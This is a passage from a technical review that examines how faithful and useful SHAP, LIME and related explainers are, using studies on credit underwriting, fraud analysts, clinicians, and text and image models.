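The contributions don't add up to the final probability. Suppose the scores for "default" and "repay" are 1.10 and −0.10. After the cutoff they become 1 and 0, so the probability of default is 100 percent. If a feature contributes 0.08 to the first score and −0.08 to the second, removing its contributions gives 1.02 and −0.02, and the probability is still 100 percent. Contributions for different applicants also start from different baselines.

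The contributions also don't show how a feature influenced the choice of the 400 rows or the coefficients fitted to them. A feature with a contribution of zero can still change the decision, because editing it may lead TICL³ to different rows and therefore a different linear model. Eisenberg and colleagues state this limit. It matters for a denial notice, which has to cover the whole process that produced the decision.

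Predictions from a faster version of TICL³ can depend heavily on steps that the contributions leave out. This version combines linear models fitted in advance, and for 44 percent of the real cases every contribution to the predicted class is zero. The predictions still differ between those cases because different cases use models with different intercepts.

Eisenberg and colleagues also replaced features with their averages, starting with those that most supported the prediction, and measured how steadily the probability fell as they replaced more. TICL³'s contributions scored 0.470, compared with 0.449 for LIME and 0.384 for Kernel SHAP applied to the same predictor. REAL-X, a learned feature selector, did better, at 0.534. In a separate comparison, the first linear model alone scored 0.610 and the full TICL³ scored 0.530, but the linear model's accuracy was 76 percent, compared with 90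 percent for the full TICL³. Simple models are easier to explain, so a good score on this test is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

A lender that wants to use TICL³'s contributions as reasons for a decision should change each listed feature and rerun the whole prediction, including the search for similar rows. If the decision doesn't change as the contribution implies, the contribution is correct only for the final linear step.

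## Testing explanations on real credit and fraud decisions

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the fullest public test of explainers on lending data. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, and Stanford researchers published it in 2022 and updated it in July 2023, so it covers boosted trees and small neural networks but no tabular foundation models. The test used real applicants, for whom nobody knows the right explanation, so the researchers compared each tool's reasons with two benchmarks: randomly picked features, and features closely correlated with the ones the tool had named.

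### 3,000 rejected card applicants

Blattner and colleagues used data from a national credit bureau on people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They trained their models on 312,715 applicants and tested them on another 337,737. The models predicted serious delinquency, a charged-off card or bankruptcy within 24 months, which happened to about 15 percent of the applicants whose outcome was known. Each record had 652 features. A logistic regression and a simple neural network used 44 of them, while boosted trees and a larger neural network used them all. The boosted trees assigned a defaulter a higher risk than a non-defaulter in 87 percent of pairs, compared with 82 percent for the logistic regression.

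The researchers treated anyone with a predicted default probability above 10 percent as rejected. They drew 3,000 such people at random and had each tool list the four features behind each rejection. Five of the seven companies in the wider study took part in this test. The researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME, for a total of nine tools, and kept the companies' results anonymous.

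Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the SHAP tools listed the features that raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. The other two ranked features by the absolute size of their contributions, so their lists could include features that lowered the predicted risk.

### Were similar applicants also rejected?

The first test imagines a rejected applicant who looks for someone with the same four problems and asks whether that person got a card.

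1. Take a rejected applicant and the four features that the tool named.
2. Find the other applicant whose values on those four features are closest.
3. Run the model on this neighbor and record whether the predicted default probability is low enough for approval.
4. Repeat for all 3,000 people, then do the same with four random features.

If the four features explain the rejection, few neighbors should get approved. The table gives the results of this test and of the second test, which changes the features. "Complex" refers to the models with 652 features.

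| Features named by | Neighbors approved: complex | Neighbors approved: logistic | Change in default probability: complex | Change in default probability: logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values (4 tools) | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| All SHAP tools (6) | 9% | 8% | −3 points | −5 points |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% | 0 points | +1 point |

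On the complex models, the four SHAP tools that used positive values did far better than chance, while LIME did only slightly better. The averages imply that about 19 percent of neighbors got approved under the two SHAP tools that ranked by absolute size. The ranking rule, a single line of code, therefore mattered a great deal. The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones.

However, like Rawal and colleagues' AXE test, the neighbor test can pass a tool that selects a feature the model ignores. If the model uses only one of two nearly identical utilization figures and the tool selects the other, the nearest neighbor will probably still be rejected, so the tool passes.

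### Does improving the named features lower the predicted risk?

The second test can catch that error because it changes the features and runs the model again. Blattner and colleagues moved each numerical feature one standard deviation in the favorable direction, staying within the range of the data. They flipped yes/no features and gave categorical features a different value at random. They then made the same kind of change to four random features and to the feature most strongly correlated with each named one. In the utilization example, changing the named figure would not affect the score, but changing the figure closely correlated with it would lower the score, so the tool would fail the test.

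The four SHAP tools that used positive values beat the correlated features on every model in the results above. LIME beat the correlated features in only 56 percent of comparisons on the complex models, but in every comparison on the logistic regression, where it also produced larger falls than SHAP. This is unsurprising because moving a feature by a fixed amount favors tools that estimate slopes, as LIME does.

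The random benchmark was probably too easy to beat. The random changes raised the predicted risk by a point on average. In a logistic regression, a favorable change can only lower the predicted risk, so some of the random changes must have been unfavorable. This happened because the procedure flipped every yes/no feature, even when that raised the risk. The researchers also ran a version that skipped unfavorable changes and report similar results, so the ranking of the tools probably holds, though the size of their lead over chance is less certain.

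Even changes based on good explanations shifted the complex models' predictions very little. The predictions fell by 4 points, which is small compared with their spread among the 3,000 people. Only 13 percent of those people dropped below the 10 percent line, compared with 2 percent after random changes. Blattner and colleagues point out that a model with hundreds of features gives little weight to any four of them, and that many of the rejected applicants started far from approval.

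### How far the tools agreed

For the logistic regression, two SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 of the four features each named. For the complex models, even the four SHAP tools that used positive values shared an average of only 1.8, and the LIME tools shared 0.3. Some of the difference arises because one of those four SHAP tools considered only continuous features whose effect always runs in one direction.

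Blattner and colleagues write that grouping related features, so that 30-day and 90-day delinquencies count as the same reason, removes most of the disagreement among the good tools, but their results support a weaker claim. With 14 groups based on the type of information, the number of shared reasons rises from 1.8 to 2.25, which leaves almost half the list in dispute. With four groups based on the type of loan, it rises to 3.1, but two lists drawn at random from four equally common groups would already share about 2.2.

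The correlations are better evidence. Features that the four tools placed at the same rank had an average correlation of 0.45 on the complex models, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. The tools often identified related information in a credit file, but a lender that switched vendors could still print different reasons.

### Four changes rarely reversed a rejection

The companies also had to propose changes that would get each person approved within 12 months. US law does not require this advice, but many people hope a denial notice will help with it. The companies received a list of which features can change in a year and in which direction, along with the changes the bureau had observed.

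| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Share approved after the changes | Changes beyond anything observed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The averages don't show the trade-off between how many applicants a tool gets approved and how much it changes their data. On the boosted trees, one tool got 98 percent of applicants approved but changed 235 features per person. The least successful tool changed four and got 7 percent approved. On the logistic regression, one tool reversed every rejection with four changes, but more than half of those changes were larger than any the bureau had recorded over a year.

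These figures may make improvement look harder than it is. Someone who pays down a card changes the balance, the utilization and several averages together, but a proposal that edits only one of them leaves out the other changes. The figures may also make improvement look easier than it is, since a person may pay off a card by taking out a personal loan.

The reasons listed for a rejection also differed from the changes proposed to reverse the decision. For about a third of the applicants, the same company's two lists had no feature in common, so a lender that wants to offer advice can't simply take it from the list of reasons. Two companies' proposed changes for the same person and model usually had nothing in common either.

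### What the study left out

The study does not test how a lender would translate the four features into the reasons on an applicant's notice, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide many feature names. This translation can introduce its own errors. A lender might combine three delinquency features into one reason and then have to find others to fill the notice, or choose wording too broad to be useful. The study also leaves out rules applied outside the model, such as automatic refusal after a bankruptcy.

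The models had not gone through the repeated reviews that lenders carry out before using a model, and the 3,000 people came from the training data. A lender would want to repeat the tests on new applicants, particularly those just above the cutoff.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project, concludes that lenders can evaluate explainers systematically without knowing the right explanation, and that no tool did best on every regulatory task. This is a convincing way to choose between tools, but it does not show that any single notice is correct, because a tool can perform best on average over 3,000 people and still be wrong about many of them.

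### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) had people make decisions using explanations, which the FinRegLab study did not. At the fraud-detection company Feedzai, three professional analysts reviewed purchases at an online retailer. The retailer's random forest automatically approves low-risk purchases and blocks high-risk ones, and the analysts decide the uncertain cases.

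In the first stage, the analysts saw only the transaction record. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case through each tree and credits every split with the change it makes to the prediction. The analysts reviewed 200 purchases in each of the first two stages and 300 with each explainer.

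The researchers selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent. The table's third column shows what accuracy would be at a fraud rate of 15 percent if the analysts caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of legitimate purchases.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Accuracy, recalculated for 15% fraud | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 62.0% | 77% | 59.5 |
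| Record and score | 51.0% | 72% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79% | 45.7 |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy. The evidence that explanations helped is weak, because none of the explainers' gains over the score alone was statistically significant. The conclusion also depends on the mix of cases. With half the purchases fraudulent, analysts were most accurate when they saw only the record. If 15 percent were fraudulent, the same detection rates would make analysts more accurate with any of the three explainers than with the record alone.

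### The same analysts, a different design

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022, final version 2024). This time 15 percent of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue, and analysts could pass a case to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 purchases. Two new conditions used fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

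The researchers also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price, and a blocked legitimate purchase as a loss of 0.8 times the price, because the customer may give up on the sale and occasionally never comes back. Suppose analysts review 100 purchases of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. The 85 legitimate ones are worth $34,000, including the customers' later purchases. Approving everything would be right 85 percent of the time but lose 15 × $300 = $4,500, or 13 percent of the possible revenue. No condition in the experiment reached 85 percent accuracy, so accuracy is a poor measure of the analysts' work.

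| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Record and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
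| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score now made analysts both faster and more accurate. The researchers assumed that each case passed to a senior colleague took ten more minutes. The share of such cases fell from 5.9 to 2.2 percent, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case. Explanations slowed the analysts down again without significantly reducing losses, and real explanations did no better than fake ones. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the largest loss.

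The explanations did make the analysts more confident in their decisions. They said they were sure of a decision 24 percent of the time with the score alone and 36 percent of the time with LIME. They also recognized that the fake explanations were poor and gave them low ratings. A team that asked only for its analysts' opinions would have chosen LIME.

Amarasinghe and colleagues find no evidence that explanations help with this task, but they can't rule out a moderate effect because each condition had only about 75 frauds. They describe the results with fake explanations as very similar to the others, but analysts caught 30 percent of frauds when shown irrelevant features as the explanation, compared with 49 percent when shown the score alone. With groups this size, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. It may still be a fluke, since this is one of many possible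 comparisons, but a larger study should check whether useless explanations distract analysts from fraud.

Another weakness is that all three analysts went through the conditions in the same order, with SHAP as the first explainer and the fake explanations last. The researchers suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end.

Too much changed between the two experiments to tell which change reversed the finding about the score. The fraud rate is a good candidate. In a sample of shared cases in the first experiment, the analysts classified 77 percent of purchases as legitimate. Anyone who approves 77 percent of cases when half are fraudulent can be right at most 73 percent of the time. The analysts' habits suited their real queue, which had a different fraud rate from the experiment. However, the score still performed worse than the record alone in the recalculated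 figures, so the arithmetic of the fraud rate does not explain the reversal by itself.

### Recent studies with clinicians and loan officers

Later experiments often measure whether people accept a model's advice, which is easier to measure than whether they decide well. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) showed clinicians a model's result alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice most readily when they saw the clinical explanation. But accepting bad advice raises this measure as much as accepting good advice.

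The wording may also have mattered more than the information. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a method that removes one feature at a time, testing both on members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted the second method more. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers compared the methods in matching formats, and they attribute the original preference largely to people preferring text to charts.

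*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes closer to measuring whether decisions are good. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses from 40 patient records without AI, with a recommended dose, and with both a recommended dose and an explanation. A panel of experts set the reference doses, and a clinician's dose counted as accurate if it changed in the same direction as the panel's and differed from it by no more than 20 percent. Accuracy improved slightly but not significantly, though a modest benefit would have been hard to detect with only eight clinicians.

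In lending, explanations have changed decisions by revealing something that people objected to. *Preference for Explainable AI* reports an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the model penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants overrode its profit-maximizing recommendations more often. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations, which would keep even a faithful explanation from improving their decisions.

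Loan officers can also improve without better explanations. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question a model's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. An experiment on explanations should therefore give all participants the same instructions. Otherwise, researchers could credit the explainer with a benefit that came from an instruction such as "check the reasons carefully".

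### Why useful and faithful can come apart

Suppose an explainer prints "billing and shipping addresses differ" beside every purchase where this is true, although the fraud model has no address feature. The explanation would be useful because it would help analysts who forget to compare addresses catch more fraud. But it would be completely unfaithful, so it would not help anyone who needed to understand the model, such as a developer trying to find out why it blocks so many legitimate purchases.

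A correct explanation can also fail to improve decisions. If the model relies on the purchase amount and the age of the account, and analysts always check both, even a perfect explanation gives them nothing new and takes time to read. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model in their experiment used the same signals as the analysts. One of the clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* said of the top feature in a SHAP explanation, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Such a match is reassuring, but it gives the clinician no reason to decide differently.

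A correct description can even suggest a remedy that doesn't work. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a workshop paper from the FinRegLab project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) studied companies that identified the features behind racial disparities in a credit model and recommended dropping them. The models built without those features were no fairer and predicted substantially worse. Automated searches over many alternative models did better, probably because they accounted for all the features at once, including those that carry the same information as the dropped ones.

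How much an explanation's usefulness matters depends on its purpose. A denial notice has to be accurate even if it helps nobody. An explanation for fraud analysts is meant to help them, so one that adds 15 seconds per case and prevents no losses should be dropped, however faithful it is. Explanations for analysts still need to be faithful, because an unfaithful one may stop helping as soon as the model or the type of fraud changes.

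### A study that separates the two

A team should first test whether the explanations are faithful to the model, without involving people, and then show analysts both explanations that passed and explanations that failed. Five experimental conditions are enough for the study with analysts.

| Condition | What the analyst sees | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The case only | The analyst's own skill |
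| Score | The case and the score | The effect of the prediction |
| Tested explanation | The same, with an explanation that passed | The total effect of explaining |
| Swapped explanation | The same, with features taken from the explanation of another case with a similar score | Whether the choice of features matters |
| Reversed explanation | The tested explanation with every direction reversed | Whether analysts use the directions |

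The false explanations have to look believable. If they cite obviously irrelevant features, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp, the test shows only that analysts can recognize nonsense. Experts who haven't seen the model's reasons can rate all the explanations for plausibility, and the team can then choose true and false ones with similar ratings. The team should also run the faithfulness test on the false explanations, since a swapped one may happen to be correct. The whole study should use past cases with known outcomes, so that a false explanation can't harm a customer.

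If tested and false explanations help analysts equally, the benefit comes from something other than accurate information about the model, perhaps from making analysts slow down. If the tested ones help more, their content matters. If the false ones do harm and the tested ones don't help, analysts are relying on explanations, and an unnoticed fault in the explainer would be dangerous.

The cases should include some where the model is wrong, because that is where an explanation could prevent a mistake. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) varied both the type of explanation and whether the AI's advice on loan requests was correct. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 19 intensive-care physicians both safe and unsafe recommendations. A study also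 needs to vary whether the explanation is faithful, separately from whether the advice is correct, because a faithful explanation may expose wrong advice and a false one may lead a doctor to reject a good decision.

Analysts should also answer a few questions about the model, such as whether its score would rise or fall if the account were a year older. The team can check the answers by running the model. If explanations improve these answers but not the decisions, analysts have learned how the model behaves, but that knowledge hasn't helped them in their work. If only the decisions improve, the explanations are probably helping in some other way, as the address reminder did.

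Each analyst should see the conditions in a different random order. Each condition needs about 385 frauds to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of frauds caught, at the usual 5 percent significance level. At a fraud rate of 15 percent, that is roughly 2,600 purchases per condition, five times as many as Amarasinghe and colleagues used. A team that can't review this many purchases can raise the share of frauds in the sample, but it should tell the analysts what that share is and recalculate the results for the fraud rate in the real queue.

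## What carries over to text and image models

Researchers first developed many of the tests in the previous sections for text or image models, and much of the research on explanations is still about them. A lender needs to know which of those results apply to its tables. A hospital that explains predictions from both blood tests and X-rays also needs to know which results for tables apply to images.

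### What a table has that a photograph lacks

A table column holds the same feature, such as income, for every applicant, but a given pixel can show part of a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, and the fifth word of a review can be anything. Tests that average over cases are therefore much less meaningful for images and text. Katakam's version of ROAR averages attributions into one ranking of features, but an average ranking of pixels may mostly reflect photographers' tendency to center their subjects. The swapped-explanation baseline also becomes too easy to beat, because a heatmap from another photograph usually highlights the wrong place, whereas another applicant's reasons could well be right for this one.

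Images are also far larger and more repetitive. A common input size is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. Even if the tester merges them into 196 square patches, computing exact Shapley values requires scoring about $10^{59}$ combinations, compared with 1,024 for the ten features in the Wells Fargo example. Neighboring pixels look nearly the same, so changing one rarely affects the prediction. This weakens any test that resets features one at a time, because almost every measured effect is close to zero.

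Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have a different problem because no value naturally stands for "removed". A lender can replace an applicant's utilization with the meaningful value of someone who barely passed. To remove part of a photograph, a tester has to paint it over, blur it or fill it with noise, and the model may never have seen such a picture in training. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead find removal harder for tables. They call it straightforward to remove a word by setting the numbers that represent it to zero, but point out that a column in a table can never hold a meaningless value. For tables, they had to average the model's output over values predicted from the other columns, a form of conditional replacement. Their point holds if the tester wants to know what the model does without any information about a feature. But a denial notice compares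 the applicant with someone the lender approved, so it helps that every value means something.

Finally, the concepts an image model uses, such as a beak, are not among its inputs in the way that "late payments" is a column in a table. A heatmap shows where in the image the model responded, but a person has to guess what it responded to. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, uses the example of a model that labels a picture as a bird. If the heatmap looks sensible, the model and the explanation may both be sound or both be flawed. If it looks wrong, one of them has failed, but the heatmap doesn't show which.

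The same ambiguity exists for tables but is easier to resolve. To test an explanation that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, the tester can change that one column and rerun the model. For an image model that supposedly relies on a bird's beak, the tester first has to decide which pixels are the beak and what to replace them with. Checks against domain knowledge are the hardest to apply to images, because an expert can't specify in advance what effect a pixel should have.

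### Predicting a model's behavior on reviews and on tables

Hase and Bansal ran the most direct comparison between text and tables. They asked people to predict a model's output, on the theory that someone who understands a model can do this. Both models were neural networks. The text model classified sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative with 81 percent accuracy, and the tabular model predicted income from the Adult data with 83 percent accuracy.

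The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They took two kinds of test.

- In the forward test, they studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They studied the same 16 cases again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the new ones.
- In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

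The model was right in half the cases, so participants could not do well by guessing the true answer. Without explanations, they predicted the model's output correctly 62.7 percent of the time on reviews and 70.7 percent on tabular data. The table gives the change in percentage points once they had explanations, with 95 percent margins of error.

| Explainer | Reviews | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
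| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype (shows a similar stored case) | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary (shows edits that flip the prediction) | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

LIME on tables is the only clear improvement, with a p-value of 0.014. LIME may help equally on text, because the gap between its results on tables and text is 10.3 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. When Hase and Bansal analyzed the same responses by type of test instead of type of data, they found one more significant result, for the prototype method in the counterfactual test. That makes two significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one on average.

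A real difference would not be surprising, though. Someone who learns from LIME that a college degree raised one person's predicted income can apply this to the next person, because everyone has a value for education. A weight for the word "funny" helps only if the next review contains that word. The altered reviews were hard for the same reason. In one, "Pretty much sucks" became "Mostly just bothers", and a weight for "sucks" doesn't help the reader predict the effect of "bothers" unless they assume the model treats the two alike.

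Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly, for either kind of data. Amarasinghe and colleagues found a similar mismatch among fraud analysts, so the warning against choosing explainers by user ratings has some support in both settings.

### Do rankings of explainers persist?

Later benchmarks replaced people with automatic tests and compared many more explainers. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* covers 17 explainers and 20 metrics on photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe an object's surface). It leaves out text on the grounds that language has its own explainers and metrics and a large comparison would be infeasible. The paper reports that rankings usually hold across datasets and model designs within one kind of data but change considerably between kinds.

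LIME, Kernel SHAP and a family of heatmap methods for image networks changed the most. The table shows their average ranks across the faithfulness metrics, where 1 is best.

| Explainer | Photographs (of 17) | Medical scans (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 14.7 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 10.6 | 7.0 |

The figures for medical scans leave out three of the eleven metrics. Those three rank all 17 explainers identically, in nearly the order the paper lists them, so the scores were probably tied. Including these metrics would make both averages 8.8, and the two methods would look better than they do on the other eight.

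LIME's poor result on photographs doesn't mean it will do poorly on a loan file. A photograph has to be divided into regions before LIME can be used, and the paper notes that the result depends heavily on how well those regions fit, whereas a loan file is already divided into columns. It also isn't safe to assume that the overall winner, Expected Gradients, will do as well on a loan file. The paper recommends this version of SHAP for neural networks as a starting point in many situations, but its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was 8.0 of 14, behind both LIME and Kernel SHAP.

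Even within image data, papers disagree about how stable the rankings are. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight explainers on six image models and four datasets, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. Different settings could produce different rankings. Rankings stayed consistent mainly between versions of one model saved at different points in the same training run. The two papers may disagree partly because the first takes medians over datasets and models before ranking, which smooths out the variation that the second measured. The second result is more relevant to a team with one model and one test.

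### Removing words and pixels

ERASER, a benchmark for text models that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, popularized masking the words an explanation names and checking whether the model's score falls. Chan and colleagues found that such metrics disagree with one another on text, as they do on tables.

The image version removes pixels or patches in order of importance. *M4* (2023), by Li, Du and colleagues, applied the same metrics to images and text. Its results for one image network show how important the random baseline is. The first column gives the average fall in the predicted probability when the tester removes the most important parts first. The second gives that fall minus the average fall when the tester removes the least important parts first. The third shows how well the explainer found a patch that the researchers had planted, where 1 is perfect. Higher is better in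 all three columns.

| Explanation | Most important first | Difference between the two orders | Planted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 0.596 | 0.007 | 0.077 |
| GradCAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.998 |

GradCAM, which draws coarse heatmaps from an image network's internal layers, scores 0.628 in the first column, only slightly above the 0.596 for random patches. Covering any part of a photograph harms the prediction, perhaps because the result no longer resembles a photograph. Subtracting the score for the opposite order removes most of this effect and moves GradCAM from last to first among the three real explainers.

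A lender can also reset the factors in both orders. In the four-factor loan, Shapley shares rank the delinquency first, then the inquiries, with history and utilization tied for last. Resetting the factors in that order lowers the log-odds by a running total of 3, 5.5, 9.5 and 9.5. In the reverse order, the totals are 4, 4, 6.5 and 9.5. The first reset therefore lowers the log-odds more in the reverse order, which a single curve would not have shown.

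Li and colleagues also include a metric that compares each explanation with the average explanation from several models. They call this average only a "pseudo ground truth", and using it repeats the mistake of treating agreement as correctness. The metric's scores had almost no correlation (−0.006) with the scores for removing the most important parts of the input first.

### Randomizing weights and planting shortcuts

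In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing an image model's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same can't be describing what the model learned. *DLBacktrace* (2024) applied this check layer by layer to a neural network for tables. But it scored image explanations with other metrics, such as pixel removal, so its results don't show whether an explainer that does well on tables also does well on images. Pereira and colleagues consider the check more useful for deep networks than for tables, and left it out of their study. A boosted-tree model has split points instead of layers of weights, so a lender would more naturally do the equivalent check by retraining the model on shuffled labels.

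Tests that plant a shortcut in the training data carry over more easily. Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, chose two words at random and changed the training labels so that every review containing both had the less common label. They trained a model on the altered data, confirmed that it followed the planted rule in at least 90 percent of the relevant cases, and measured how often an explainer listed the two words. They used three sets of reviews and five types of model, including random forests and boosted trees.

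These models received a list of the words in each review rather than its sentences, so the data was effectively a very wide table with one column per word. This makes the study unusually relevant to tabular models. The simplest explainer, which repeatedly removes whichever word changes the output most, did best on most of the complex models. It beat LIME and SHAP there even though the planted rule was an interaction between two words, but it did worse than both on single decision trees. SHAP did poorly on boosted trees, possibly because the researchers used the general version instead of TreeExplainer.

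Sippy and colleagues recognize that a model can follow the planted rule by using a different word that always appears with the chosen one. Repeating the test with many random rules doesn't always keep the comparison between explainers fair, though they argue that it does because it treats all explainers alike. Suppose two correlated words always appear together and the model uses only one of them. A faithful explainer lists only that word, which matches the planted rule about half the time. An explainer that lists both words matches it every time, and repeating the test won't remove its advantage. A lender that plants a rule in its own data should therefore break the correlation and check which column the model uses, as in the known-answer tests for tables.

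The planted patches in *M4* have the opposite weakness of being too easy to find. All three real explainers found them almost perfectly, so the test can identify an explainer that doesn't work at all but can't rank the ones that do.

### Image tests applied to table rows

Some methods have moved from images to tables. Pereira and colleagues' Selectivity metric is the image test called pixel flipping. The software required images as input, so they reshaped each table row into an image format and treated every feature as a pixel. This is harmless because the test replaces features in a given order, regardless of which pixels are neighbors.

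Other image tests depend on spatial layout. Localization tests check whether a heatmap falls inside the region that contains the object. Columns in a table have no such region, since a lender could reorder them without changing anything. Pereira and colleagues left these tests out.

The complexity metric has the reverse problem. It treats every feature separately, which suits a table. On photographs, it rates a heatmap covering one compact area as more complex than a scattering of single pixels, although most people would find the compact area easier to understand. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* therefore advises caution with these scores.

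### SHAP on the internal features of a language model

Researchers can treat a text model like a tabular one by using its internal activity as the columns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on such features using sentences from movie reviews and GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters.

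1. Convert the model's activity in one middle layer into 32,768 features.
2. Train a logistic regression, called a probe, to tell from these features whether a sentence is positive or negative. It was right 76 percent of the time.
3. Compute SHAP values for the probe and average them over 2,000 sentences.
4. Increase one feature at a time inside GPT-2 (this is called steering) and measure how far the model's preference moves between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.
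5. Compare the SHAP values with the measured effects for the 116 features that the probe uses and that are active in at least 5 percent of sentences.

The size of a feature's SHAP value correlated weakly with the size of its effect (0.256), but their directions were uncorrelated (−0.054). When a small neural network replaced the logistic regression, the correlation was 0.279 for size and −0.157 for direction, though the correlation for direction was not statistically significant.

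The missing correlation in direction says little about SHAP, because averaging removes the information. For a logistic regression, the SHAP value of a feature in one sentence is the feature's weight times its distance from the average of 100 background sentences. The mean over 2,000 sentences is then

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average in the 2,000 sentences and $\mu_j$ its average in the background. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the two averages differ only by chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.5 and an average of 1.02 in the test sentences. If the background average happens to be 1.00, the result is +0.01, and if it happens to be 1.04, the result is −0.01. The sign depends on which 100 sentences the researchers drew. The probe's raw weights keep their signs, and their correlation with the direction of the measured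 effects was 0.410.

SHAP values for single sentences avoid this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with the effect of switching off features active in the sentence, and found a correlation in direction of 0.144 for the logistic regression and 0.094 for the neural network. These correlations are higher than those for the averaged values in the same test, but still weak.

However, SHAP explained the probe, while the effects came from GPT-2. This is like explaining one lender's model and testing the explanation on another's. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people who study internal features want to understand the language model, not the probe. SHAP's values for the probe, a logistic regression, are exact, so much of the mismatch must come from the difference between the probe and GPT-2. The study is good evidence against treating an explanation of a probe as an explanation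 of the language model, but it does little to show that SHAP misdescribes the model it is used to explain.

They also ran a known-answer test with 100 pairs of sentences. In one version they added a sentiment phrase to a neutral sentence, and in the other they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then measured how often a feature whose activity had changed received a higher SHAP score than one whose activity had not. The result was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, where guessing gives 0.5. They suggest that deletions scored lower because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a deleted word leaves its own features at zero, where they contribute little.

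### Why a table of internal features is not a loan file

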